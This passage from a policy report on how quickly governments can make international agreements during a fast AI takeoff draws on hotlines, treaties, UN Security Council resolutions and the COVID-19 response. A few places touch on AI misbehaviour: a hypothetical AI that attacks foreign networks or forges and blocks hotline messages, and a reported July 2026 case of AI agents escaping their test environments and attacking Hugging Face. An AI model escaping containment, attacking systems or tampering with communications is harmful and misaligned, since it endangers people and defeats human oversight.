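Neither the hotline nor the notification treaty required governments to give up weapons or close plants. They also needed little verification. Either side could test the hotline by sending a message, and the notification treaty had no inspections. A country might fail to report an accident without other governments noticing, but those governments were not relying on the treaty to keep a military balance.

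The Chernobyl treaties suggest that agreements take longer to enter into force when countries need new laws for them. Governments adopted both treaties on the same day, with the same low threshold for entry into force, but the assistance treaty took effect four months after the notification treaty. The Los Angeles Times reported that many countries would need new laws for the assistance treaty. Among other things, they had to give foreign emergency workers immunity from arrest and taxation. Under the notification treaty, governments mostly had to name a contact point and pass on information.

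Having only two parties probably helped with the hotline, but a large group of countries also moved quickly after Chernobyl. Entry into force required only a few countries, so those that were willing could start without the rest. This works well for sharing warnings, because each country that joins makes the system more useful, but less well for limits on AI development.

Agreements with these features can still be slow. The Incidents at Sea agreement had two parties, no limits on the number of weapons and no inspectors, yet it took four years because one government did not want to start talking. A crisis can make governments more willing to negotiate, but it can also make them less willing, as the U-2 incident did in the 1960 test-ban talks. Looking only at crises that led to agreements therefore probably makes crises seem more helpful than they are.

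### What happens if nobody answers?

Moscow and Washington used their hotline during crises such as the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, when the United States explained its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean. According to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline*, US defence secretary Robert McNamara discovered during that war that the line ended at the Pentagon and ordered a connection to the White House. However, a photo caption in TT's *Washington Moscow Hotline* (2013) says there was already a direct relay in 1963, so the original connection may have been better than this story suggests.

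China and the United States have had more trouble reaching each other. In November 2007, after about 19 months of discussion, they agreed to set up a hotline between their defence ministries. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. China declined, saying the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The two countries' defence ministers did not speak by phone until April 2024, by which time both Wei and his successor had left office.

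A government may refuse to talk because it is angry, because it has not decided what to say, or because it benefits from the other side's uncertainty. Better equipment would not remove any of these reasons. Regular calls between officials who know each other might help, but a government can also cancel them.

### What could a hotline do about an AI system?

A hotline works best when the danger is that one government will misunderstand another. In 1967 the United States could explain its fleet movements because it knew where its ships were going and could redirect them. But a government might not know what an AI system inside one of its companies was doing, or be able to stop it. The head of the Soviet delegation described a similar problem after Chernobyl, saying the delay occurred because officials had not understood the scale of the accident.

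A message could still be useful if an AI system attacked another country's computer networks without its developer's knowledge. A quick call might persuade that country not to retaliate, and the AI incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 might be used for such a call. A warning could also give other governments time to disconnect vulnerable systems, much as a warning about fallout gives them time to restrict contaminated food. But governments would have to believe the warning and know how to respond.

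They would also need a reason to send it. Instruments in other countries can detect fallout, so a government can't hide a large nuclear accident indefinitely. An AI incident inside a data centre might leave no trace abroad, and reporting it could reveal how advanced the country's systems are.

An AI system capable of serious attacks might also try to block or forge messages. Since 2008 the Moscow–Washington line has been a secure computer link that carries email. The line's old one-time tapes would have an advantage against such a system, because extra computing power does not help break their encryption if the operators use them correctly, but they would not help if the system controlled the terminal.

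In a takeoff lasting a week, governments could rely only on lines that already worked and responses they had already agreed on. With four months, they could probably lease circuits and exchange equipment as quickly as they did in 1963, but only if they did not again take 190 days to get from a proposal to a signature.

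## Can governments act without waiting for ratification?

Governments do not always have to wait for ratification. They can make a political commitment, which is not legally binding. A US president can make an executive agreement, which is binding but does not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Governments can also apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, or act on their own and invite a rival to do the same.

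In the examples below, agreements took effect between two and six months after governments settled the text. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents exchanged promises of nuclear cuts within eight days, without a joint text. Governments could still spend years bargaining over what an agreement should contain.

| Method | Example | Bargaining | Text to first effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | Final nuclear deal with Iran | 20 months after an interim deal | 6 months |
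| Executive agreement | SALT I limits on offensive missiles | 2 years 6 months | 4 months |
| Provisional application | General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade | About 6 months | 2 months |
| Reciprocal unilateral steps | Bush and Gorbachev, 1991 | No joint text | 8 days between the two announcements |

### Why do governments choose informal agreements?

The political scientist Charles Lipson argues in *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991) that informal agreements are the most common form of international cooperation. He counts everything from spoken deals to detailed executive agreements as informal. He argues that governments choose them to avoid a formal and visible pledge, to get around the political obstacles to ratification, to agree quickly and quietly, and to keep the freedom to change or abandon the deal later.

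His argument allows that informal agreements can deal with matters as important as those in treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis informally, partly through a secret American promise to remove missiles from Turkey. Kennedy could hardly have asked the Senate to ratify that promise without making it public.

But an informal promise may be less believable than a treaty. Lipson explains that a treaty stakes a country's reputation on keeping its word. A government that wants the freedom to leave an agreement therefore gives its partners a reason to doubt that it will stay. This doubt matters more for AI limits than for a hotline, because a country that stopped developing AI while its rival continued could fall permanently behind.

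Flexibility could still be useful in an AI takeoff, because governments would not know which capabilities would appear next.

### Political commitments: the Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows that governments can skip ratification and still take a long time to agree. European governments began talks with Iran about its nuclear programme in 2003. On 24 November 2013, Iran reached an interim deal with the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to limit its enrichment of uranium, which can fuel reactors or bombs, in return for limited relief from sanctions.

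The interim deal took effect on 20 January 2014, 57 days after negotiators agreed to it. They hoped to finish a full agreement within months but extended their deadline several times. They had to settle how much enrichment Iran could keep, what inspectors could see and when the other countries would lift sanctions. They agreed on the final text on 14 July 2015, almost 20 months after agreeing to the interim deal.

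Nobody had to ratify that text, but the US Congress still had a role. *International Law and Agreements*, a legal guide for Congress (Mulligan, 2023), cites a 2015 law that required the president to report any nuclear agreement with Iran, binding or not, so that Congress could consider rejecting it. President Obama could have vetoed a rejection, and his opponents would have needed two-thirds of both houses to override him. This meant that 34 senators, the number needed to block a treaty, could have saved the deal. In the end, supporters in the Senate prevented a resolution of rejection from passing.

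The Iran nuclear deal took effect on 16 January 2016, six months after the final text. Iran used part of that time to remove thousands of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and to ship most of its enriched uranium abroad. IAEA inspectors then confirmed that it had done the required work. This physical work took months, so ratification would not have been the only source of delay. The IAEA already had inspectors in Iran, so it did not have to build an inspectorate.

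The United States left the deal on 8 May 2018 under a new president, Donald Trump, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them about a year later.

Governments trying to limit AI during a takeoff could learn more from the interim deal than from the final one. The interim deal took effect in less than two months and put limits in place while the harder talks continued. But those limits depended on inspectors who could measure enrichment, and no comparable body now inspects AI data centres. Governments can make vaguer political commitments without inspectors, as they have in AI summit declarations, but then they cannot check whether others comply.

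### Executive agreements

Executive agreements are routine in the United States. Mulligan cites estimates that they account for more than 90% of the country's international agreements. There are three kinds:

- Congress can authorise an agreement by passing an ordinary law, either before or after the president negotiates it. This takes a majority in both houses.
- The president can make an agreement under a treaty that the Senate has already approved.
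- The president can make a "sole" executive agreement using powers that the Constitution gives to the president alone. The 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War is an example.

A president can make an international agreement without a new vote only if it is a sole executive agreement or the authority for it is already in place. Congress could therefore save time by authorising an AI agreement before a takeoff began. It could define what the president may accept, as it has done for some agreements on data sharing and foreign aid.

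American law makes executive agreements harder to use for arms control. A 1961 law generally prevents the president from committing the country to limit its armed forces or weapons in a militarily significant way without a treaty or a further act of Congress. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, among other treaties, it declared that it would consider such limits only as treaties. A cap on civilian AI development might fall outside these rules, but a president would have trouble arguing this if the armed forces depended on the same AI systems.

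The SALT I talks produced a treaty on missile defences and an interim executive agreement on offensive missiles, so they allow a rough comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union signed both on the same day in May 1972. The Senate approved the treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority, in early August. The executive agreement needed only simple majorities in both houses, but Congress did not finish approving it until late September, partly because senators debated an amendment about the terms of future treaties. Both took effect on 3 October.

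Even a valid agreement might not give the president the power to enforce it against AI companies. Mulligan explains that courts have ranked sole executive agreements below conflicting federal laws on matters that the Constitution assigns to Congress. Many agreements also need domestic legislation before a court can enforce them. A president could promise another country that American companies would stop a training run, but would still need a law allowing the government to stop it. Congress could pass such a law in advance.

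The executive branch must report many agreements to Congress after the president makes them. Since September 2023 the rules have also covered non-binding deals likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy, but not those made under military or intelligence powers. Reporting gives Congress a chance to object but does not by itself delay an agreement.

These shortcuts apply only to the United States. If China or another partner needed approval from its own legislature, an American executive agreement would not speed up that approval.

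### Provisional application

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 treaty about how treaties work, lets states apply all or part of another treaty before it enters into force. Under Article 25, they can do this if the treaty allows it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. A state can normally stop by telling the others that it does not intend to join. Until then, the provisions it applies are legally binding, unlike a political commitment.

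Applying a treaty provisionally can start inspections sooner. States began applying the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in July 1992, nearly four months before it fully entered into force, and inspections started at once. Syria applied the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally for a month in 2013 before it became a full party. Iran began applying the IAEA's additional inspection agreement provisionally on the day the nuclear deal took effect. Iran stopped in February 2021 without having ratified the agreement.

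The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the longest-running example. Governments finished it in Geneva on 30 October 1947, and eight of them, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France, applied it provisionally from 1 January 1948, 63 days later. They meant it as a stopgap until they could create an International Trade Organization, but the US Congress never approved that body. Governments therefore went on applying GATT provisionally for 47 years, until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

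GATT took effect quickly partly because national legislatures had to do little at first. Governments had to apply many of its rules only as far as their existing laws allowed, so they could keep some older trade barriers. This exception made the agreement easier to start but protected some of the practices that the rules were meant to end. An AI treaty with the same exception might exempt data centres from inspection in any country whose laws did not let inspectors enter private property.

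Such wording can also cause expensive disputes. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, opened for signature in December 1994 and took effect in April 1998. Its signatories agreed to apply it provisionally in the meantime, unless this conflicted with their own laws. Russia signed but never ratified it.

Former shareholders of Yukos, a Russian oil company that the authorities had broken up, used the treaty to bring claims against Russia. In 2014 arbitrators awarded them more than $50 billion. Russia argued that its laws did not allow the treaty's arbitration rules to apply before ratification. A Dutch court agreed in 2016 and cancelled the awards, but a higher court restored them in 2020. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last appeal in October 2025, more than 30 years after Russia signed the treaty.

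Russia had ended provisional application in 2009, but the treaty still protected existing investments for another 20 years. After this case, governments may be reluctant to accept a treaty provisionally unless they know exactly what they are accepting. Drafters can help by listing the provisions that apply early. New START's negotiators did this, but their list did not include on-site inspections, which had to wait for ratification.

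Some constitutions also require a legislature to approve provisional application, which removes much of the time it saves. Provisional application works best when governments have a finished text and need to act on it before ratification, but it does not help them write the text.

### The nuclear cuts of 1991

Governments can avoid negotiating a text if each announces its own measures. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush said that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, withdraw similar weapons from ships and take its bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to take comparable steps but said he would go ahead regardless. Eight days later, on 5 October, Gorbachev announced similar cuts. He also promised to take 503 long-range missiles off alert and to stop nuclear tests for a year.

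The first measures took effect almost immediately, and American bombers came off alert the day after Bush's speech. The United States took about nine months to bring its ground- and sea-launched short-range weapons back from overseas. Koch, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, reports that the total American nuclear stockpile fell by 50% between 1990 and 1994, its largest reduction ever in so short a time.

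Bush had an urgent reason to avoid formal talks. In August 1991, Soviet officials detained Gorbachev for three days in a failed coup, and American officials worried about who controlled the Soviet nuclear weapons. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, find that governments often act alone when a danger seems too urgent for long negotiations. The same reasoning could apply to an AI takeoff.

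Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* presents the 1991 measures as an alternative model for arms control, but the conditions were unusually good. The two governments had signed START I less than two months earlier. Bush told Gorbachev about the measures privately before announcing them, and the National Security Archive (2016) traces some of them to proposals that Gorbachev had made years before. The Soviet Union was also in an economic crisis, and one Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's cuts would save about 11 billion roubles.

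Both countries had also largely finished modernising their nuclear forces, and some of the weapons were no longer much use to them. The US Navy, for example, already wanted to remove nuclear-armed cruise missiles from its surface ships. Bidgood and Revill recommend acting when rivals are at similar stages of modernisation, and they expect less reciprocation now because nuclear powers are renewing or expanding their arsenals. Countries in an AI takeoff would be in an even worse position, because they would be giving up systems that were becoming more valuable each month.

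Rivals do not always match unilateral steps. In July 1985 Gorbachev announced a halt to Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join. American officials dismissed the offer as propaganda, partly because he made it public only a day after writing to President Reagan. The Soviet Union stopped testing for about a year and a half, while the United States continued. Bidgood and Revill think the halt helped revive talks on testing.

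There was no agreed way to verify the 1991 promises. Satellites could help confirm that bombers or missiles were off alert, but not how many small warheads remained in storage. American officials later accused Russia of not carrying out all of its pledges. Secret AI training could be at least as hard to check. A government might still take unilateral steps that others could see, such as shutting down a large data centre, since its rival could observe the result before deciding whether to respond.

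### Are informal agreements easier to abandon?

Critics of informal agreements often point to the Iran nuclear deal. Mulligan explains that a president who can make a political commitment or sole executive agreement alone can also end it alone. Each new government may therefore reconsider its predecessor's promises.

But presidents can also leave treaties without asking the Senate. This became normal practice during the 20th century, and courts have dismissed several lawsuits that challenged it. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights over other members' territory. The Justice Department called the requirement unconstitutional, and the United States left the treaty in 2020.

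Other ratified treaties have not lasted either. The United States withdrew from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and from the INF Treaty in 2019. Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva noted in *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* (2025) that New START was the last remaining US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, and it expired two months later. They still prefer legally binding agreements because these define obligations more clearly and are harder to leave.

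There is some evidence that ratified agreements last longer. The missile defence treaty lasted 30 years, while the United States stayed in the Iran deal for only 28 months after it took effect. But ratification itself may not be the reason, because a treaty needs broad support to pass the Senate, and that support may be what keeps it in force. Obama chose a political commitment for Iran partly because he could not have won 67 votes for a treaty.

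Treaties usually require notice before a state leaves. The missile defence, INF and Open Skies treaties each required six months' notice, which would give other countries time to prepare if the departing state kept to the limits until it left. But a state might stop complying earlier. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, although the treaty had no provision for suspension, according to Fella and colleagues. A state could also break any agreement in secret.

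An AI agreement might not need to last decades to be useful. A promise that lasted 28 months would outlast an 18-month takeoff but not a 36-month one, and a short takeoff might begin and end under the same president. Governments facing a takeoff of a year or less would therefore lose little by skipping ratification, provided they could still verify compliance. An agreement doesn't have to be legally binding to include inspections. The Iran deal had them without being binding, while the Biological Weapons Convention has none even though it is a binding treaty.

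## How fast can the UN Security Council bind every state?

The UN Security Council can impose a legal duty on every UN member within days, as long as no permanent member vetoes it. In August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council ordered all states to stop trading with Iraq. It has also made two sets of general rules for all states. It took 17 days to adopt the rules on terrorist financing and seven months to adopt those on keeping weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. Many states then took years to carry them out.

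### Why does a Council decision need no ratification?

When governments join the UN, they agree in advance to carry out the Security Council's decisions, under Article 25 of the UN Charter, its founding treaty. Chapter VII lets the Council order measures such as sanctions, or authorise force, once it has found a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Under Article 103, duties under the Charter override those in other treaties.

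The Council has 15 members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A binding decision needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it, but not by abstaining. The Council can bind the 178 UN members that have no vote.

Whether a resolution binds states also depends on its wording. The main part of the UN Security Council's *2001 Security Council Resolution 1373 on Threats to International Peace and Security* (2001) begins "Decides that all States shall", which creates a duty, whereas phrases such as "calls upon" normally do not.

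| Resolution | Counted from | Adopted | Time | Main duties fall on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 661 (trade with Iraq) | Invasion of Kuwait, 2 August 1990 | 6 August 1990 | 4 days | All states |
| 1373 (terrorist financing) | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 28 September 2001 | 17 days | All states |
| 2118 (Syria's chemical weapons) | Chemical attack of 21 August 2013 | 27 September 2013 | 37 days | Syria |
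| 1540 (weapons of mass destruction and terrorists) | US proposal, 23 September 2003 | 28 April 2004 | 7 months | All states |

Only the Iraq sanctions would have fitted into a one-week takeoff. They were also the simplest measure, since governments already had customs officers and knew how to stop trade.

### Terrorist financing after September 2001

Resolution 1373 told every state to criminalize collecting money for terrorism. It also set up a committee to monitor what states did and asked states to report to it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001).

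Some of these rules were already in a convention on terrorist financing that the UN General Assembly had adopted in December 1999. Only four states had ratified it before the attacks. It took effect in April 2002, after 22 states had ratified it and more than two years after its adoption. Resolution 1373 had made some of the convention's main duties binding on every state six months earlier.

The attacks also led many governments to sign the convention itself. Elsig and Milewicz report in *The Politics of Treaty Signature* that the number of signatories rose from 42 to 131 within three months, but ratification was slow in many of those states. They attribute the rush to sign partly to a strong consensus among diplomats in New York, who had much less influence over their parliaments.

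Elsig and Milewicz found a similar pattern in 52 treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005. States that participated more in the negotiations were more likely to sign, but not necessarily to ratify. A wave of signatures after an AI disaster would therefore be weak evidence that binding limits would soon follow.

### Weapons of mass destruction

In a September 2003 speech to the General Assembly, President George W. Bush asked the Council for a resolution on weapons proliferation. The five permanent members negotiated among themselves for most of the next six months and gave the ten elected members a draft in late March 2004. The Council unanimously adopted resolution 1540 five weeks later.

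Resolution 1540 requires all states to adopt and enforce laws that stop terrorists and other non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It asked states to report on their measures by 28 October 2004, six months after its adoption. According to *Implementing Resolution 1540* (Olberg, 2006), only about 50 states, roughly a quarter of the UN's members, met that deadline.

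The date of a country's report does not prove whether the country had the necessary laws or enforced them. The 1540 Committee, which monitors the resolution, does not publish a compliance rate, and its *1540 Matrices*, tables of each country's measures, come with a warning that they are "not a tool for measuring compliance". But the committee's general assessments suggest that implementation remained incomplete for years. Seven years after the resolution, the 1540 Committee (2011) reported that implementation had improved but that "much work remains to be done".

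The Council took seven months to create the duty and originally set up the committee to monitor it for no more than two years. WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal 'shows Security Council flexibility'* (2022) reports that the Council has extended the mandate several times, most recently until November 2032, 28 years after it created the duty.

### Syria's chemical weapons

In Syria, the Council moved from a decision to inspections much faster. On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack killed hundreds of people in a Damascus suburb. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia, Syria's ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead.

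| Step | Date | Days after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia agree on a framework for disarmament | 14 September 2013 | 24 |
| Syria gives the OPCW its first information on its weapons | 19 September 2013 | 29 |
| OPCW adopts a plan, and the Council makes it binding | 27 September 2013 | 37 |
| Inspectors arrive | 1 October 2013 | 41 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention enters into force for Syria | 14 October 2013 | 54 |
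| OPCW sets detailed requirements for destruction | 15 November 2013 | 86 |
| Last declared chemicals leave Syria | 23 June 2014 | 306 |

American and Russian negotiators wrote the framework in Geneva. It set the main terms, including elimination by mid-2014, and the OPCW (2013) based its accelerated programme on them. Resolution 2118 then ordered Syria to comply with that programme. Syria also applied the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally until it entered into force there. Inspections could start within days because the OPCW had been inspecting chemical weapons sites for 16 years and Syria had agreed to let its inspectors in.

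The Council achieved a great deal in ten months, but mostly with the weapons Syria chose to reveal, and the chemical weapons programme did not end. In 2017 investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin that April, nearly three years after the last declared chemicals left the country. The OPCW spent years questioning gaps in Syria's declaration. After the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 undeclared sites might have been involved in chemical weapons work.

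Resolution 2118 also did not impose automatic penalties. The United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013) reports that the Council agreed to impose Chapter VII measures if Syria failed to comply. The Council still needed another vote to impose them. In February 2017 a draft resolution on sanctions for chemical attacks received the necessary nine votes, but Russia and China vetoed it.

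### Should the Council make laws for everyone?

Before 2001 the Council usually gave orders about a particular country or conflict. Resolution 1373 instead set general rules with no end date, much as a treaty does. Paul Szasz, a former UN lawyer, discussed the change in his 2002 article *The Security Council Starts Legislating*.

Critics argue that the Charter lets the Council respond to specific threats but not legislate for the world. They say fifteen governments should not write permanent rules for the rest, especially when five of them can veto anything they dislike. India and Pakistan raised such objections before the vote on resolution 1540. They also objected to the Council telling national parliaments what laws to pass.

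Supporters reply that the Charter gives the Council wide discretion over how to deal with a threat, and that terrorism is a threat in many countries at once. A new treaty would take years and would not bind states that refused to join, and terrorists might then operate there. Some supporters accept that the Council should legislate only in emergencies, when existing treaties leave a serious gap.

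The Council addressed some objections to resolution 1540. It held an open debate in which countries without a vote could speak. In the final text, it let states choose their own laws and specified that the resolution did not change their obligations under existing weapons treaties. Pakistan, then an elected member, voted for the resolution. The consultation probably helped win support, but it took time that governments might not have in a takeoff lasting a few months.

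The legal objection has not stopped the Council, and no court has a general power to strike down its resolutions. But the Council relies on national and regional authorities to carry them out, and courts can block the measures they take. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled a European measure that froze a Saudi businessman's assets under a Council sanctions programme, because he had not had a fair chance to challenge the freeze. An AI company might bring a similar case if a government shut down its data centre on the Council's orders.

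### Has the Council imposed any duties on AI?

The Council has held at least five formal meetings on AI or on new technologies including AI, and none is known to have produced a legal obligation.

| Date | Presidency | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Opportunities and risks of AI |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | AI and international security |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | AI and international security |
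| 23 September 2026 | France | Safety risks of the most advanced AI |
| 24 November 2026 | Latvia | New technologies and conflict resolution |

Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists no past Council resolution on AI, only a 2024 presidential statement on science and technology in general. Such statements need the agreement of all 15 members but do not normally create legal duties. Members disagreed about whether the Council should address AI, and some preferred the General Assembly or specialised forums.

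France called the September 2026 meeting after several serious incidents. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the September meeting was the Council's first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Council had first met on AI 38 months earlier, a gap longer than a three-year takeoff.

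OpenAI head Sam Altman, Anthropic head Dario Amodei, Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue and AI scientist Yoshua Bengio spoke. Amodei asked for common testing standards, better verification, international reporting of serious incidents, and agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

The United States and China took opposite positions. China's ambassador called for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme of control, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. China may support regulation in general without accepting limits on its own companies, but American opposition alone would be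 enough to block a resolution.

Before her country's meeting in November, Latvia's ambassador said that the Council did not intend to create global AI regulations, which she described as a matter for the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. But the Assembly cannot impose them on states, because its resolutions on such matters are recommendations. Latvia and Greece have also set up an informal expert group on emerging threats, which might help members recognise a dangerous development sooner but cannot order a response.

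### What could the Council do during a takeoff?

The United States and China lead AI development, and either can veto a Security Council resolution that limits it. They would therefore have to agree first, and Russia, France and the United Kingdom would have to choose not to veto the resolution. The Council is mainly a way to extend an agreement between the leading states to everyone else.

The Security Council can bind every state quickly. It adopted resolution 2118 13 days after the US-Russian framework, and it endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran six days after negotiators finished the text. If the United States and China had already agreed on AI limits, the Council could probably bind other states within two weeks. That would fit into a four-month takeoff only if the two governments finished bargaining early enough.

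Such a resolution could stop companies from moving dangerous work to countries outside the original agreement. It could, for example, require every state to license large data centres or ban certain training runs. Countries without such laws would still have to pass them, and many would probably be slow, as they were with resolution 1540. The Council could save time by naming the few states with enough advanced chips to matter and giving them much shorter deadlines.

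A narrower resolution might be easier to pass. Resolution 1540 already requires states to stop terrorists from developing biological weapons, with or without AI. The Council could add specific duties, such as requiring safeguards on AI models that could help terrorists develop them. The permanent members could accept such rules without giving up AI systems they wanted for themselves, just as they accepted resolutions 1373 and 1540 without having to disarm.

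Even if the United States and China voted for limits on the leading AI companies, either country could later violate those limits and veto any penalty. Each would have to rely on its own ability to detect cheating and respond, as it would under an agreement made outside the UN.

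## Did COVID-19 speed up international agreement?

COVID-19 led to quick cooperation on vaccines but not to quick treaties. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. By late April, WHO and its partners had launched a scheme to develop and share vaccines. Governments also decided to write a treaty for future pandemics, the Pandemic Agreement, but countries still could not sign it in November 2026. A partial waiver of vaccine patents took 20 months, and a set of amendments to WHO's health rules took more than three years.

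### The emergency response and the treaty

| Date | Time since the declaration | Response to COVID-19 | Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 3 months | Vaccine-sharing partnership launched | |
| November 2020 | 9 months | | European Council president Charles Michel proposes a treaty |
| December 2020 | 10 months | UK authorises the first vaccine with results from a large trial | |
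| February 2021 | 13 months | First shared doses reach Ghana | |
| March 2021 | 14 months | | More than 20 national leaders call for a treaty |
| December 2021 | 22 months | | Governments agree to negotiate |
| May 2023 | 3 years 3 months | WHO ends the emergency | |
| May 2024 | 4 years 4 months | | Negotiators miss their deadline |
| May 2025 | 5 years 4 months | | Governments adopt the text without a key annex |
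| November 2026 | 6 years 9 months | | Annex still unfinished |

The vaccines came quickly because governments and companies didn't need an international agreement to make them. Scientists had already studied related viruses, and rich countries paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Russia registered a vaccine even earlier, in August 2020, before testing it in a large trial.

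Sharing the vaccines did require cooperation. The partnership of April 2020 had a vaccine arm, COVAX, which pooled money from many countries to buy doses for all of them. Governments could join without ratifying anything, so COVAX started quickly. But it could not stop rich countries from buying most of the early supply for themselves, and in spring 2021 India restricted exports from the factory that COVAX relied on most. COVAX had hoped to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, but it did not reach its first billion until January 2022.

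The treaty talks started much later. Nobody with much influence proposed a treaty in the first nine months, and governments took another year to agree on a mandate. An 18-month takeoff would have been over by then. After agreeing on the mandate, governments negotiated at a fairly normal speed. They held 13 formal rounds, according to IISD (2025), and adopted the agreement about three and a half years after the mandate, compared with a median of 3 years 10 months for the environmental treaties.

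### Where does the Pandemic Agreement stand?

Negotiators finished the main text partly by postponing its most disputed section, an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". Countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and in return they would get a share of the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies developed using that material.

The adopted main text (WHO, 2025) already sets some of the terms. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of its output as it is produced. It would donate at least half of that share and reserve the rest for WHO at affordable prices. But the annex still has to define "participating manufacturer" and set most of the other terms.

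Governments also decided not to open the agreement for signature until they had adopted the annex. They planned to adopt it in May 2026, but that month they extended the talks by up to a year, as The Straits Times' *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026) reports. The ninth round of annex talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text, though negotiators reported significant progress. They plan three more rounds between January and March 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

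The Pandemic Agreement therefore has no signatures or ratifications. It will take effect 30 days after the 60th ratification. The High Seas Treaty also needed 60 ratifications, and it took 2 years 7 months from adoption to entry into force. If governments adopt the annex on time and ratification follows the same pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect around December 2029, almost ten years after WHO declared the emergency. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chaired an independent review of the COVID-19 response, was a little more optimistic. In May 2026 she thought it could take another two to three years.

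The adopting resolution urges governments to follow the relevant parts of the agreement voluntarily if a pandemic begins before then. That could help with some measures, such as publishing the terms of vaccine purchases. It would not by itself give WHO the 20% share, because the manufacturers would not have signed the contracts.

### Why did the health-rule amendments need no ratification?

The International Health Regulations are binding rules on how countries detect, report and respond to outbreaks. Governments adopted the current version in 2005, two years after the SARS outbreak. On 1 June 2024 they agreed on a large set of amendments. The negotiations were intense and took two years, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. The amendments created a new alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and a mechanism to coordinate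 funding for countries' health defences.

As South Centre (2025) explains, the two sets of rules rest on different articles of WHO's constitution. The Pandemic Agreement is a treaty under Article 19, so each country must ratify it. The health rules come under Article 21, which lets WHO's annual assembly adopt regulations on certain subjects, including the spread of disease. These regulations bind every member that does not object in time. Countries accepted this procedure when they joined WHO, and unlike the procedure for adjusting the Montreal Protocol, it lets them opt out.

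For most countries, the process went as follows:

1. WHO's director-general formally notified governments of the amendments on 19 September 2024, 110 days after their adoption.
2. Governments had ten months, until 19 July 2025, to reject any of the amendments or enter a reservation. A statement to the UK Parliament describes this as the period for the country's domestic review.
3. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for countries that had not rejected them.

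Under earlier rules, the last two steps would have taken two years. In 2022, governments shortened the period for objections from 18 months to 10 and the wait before entry into force from 24 months to 12. Governments can therefore speed up this kind of procedure when they choose to.

Even so, the amendments took about three years and four months from the beginning of negotiations, slightly too long for a 36-month takeoff. The opt-out procedure saved governments from having to ratify the amendments, but they still had to negotiate the text. Those negotiations were also easier than the treaty negotiations, because governments were revising existing rules and could leave the system for sharing pathogens to the treaty.

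The United States used the opt-out to reject the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, according to ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules Aimed At Improving Preparedness* (2025). A few other countries also rejected them. The amendments could work without these countries because the rest can still report outbreaks to one another.

The Pandemic Agreement allows the same approach for minor changes. Once it is in force, the parties can let new technical or administrative annexes take effect after six months for every party that has not objected. Other amendments need acceptance by two-thirds of the parties.

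### What happened to the patent waiver?

On 2 October 2020, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to let countries suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on COVID-19 vaccines, treatments, tests and equipment. Supporters hoped that more factories could then make these products. The European Union, the United Kingdom and Switzerland objected that patents were not the main obstacle and that a waiver would discourage research. In May 2021, the United States backed a waiver, but only for vaccines.

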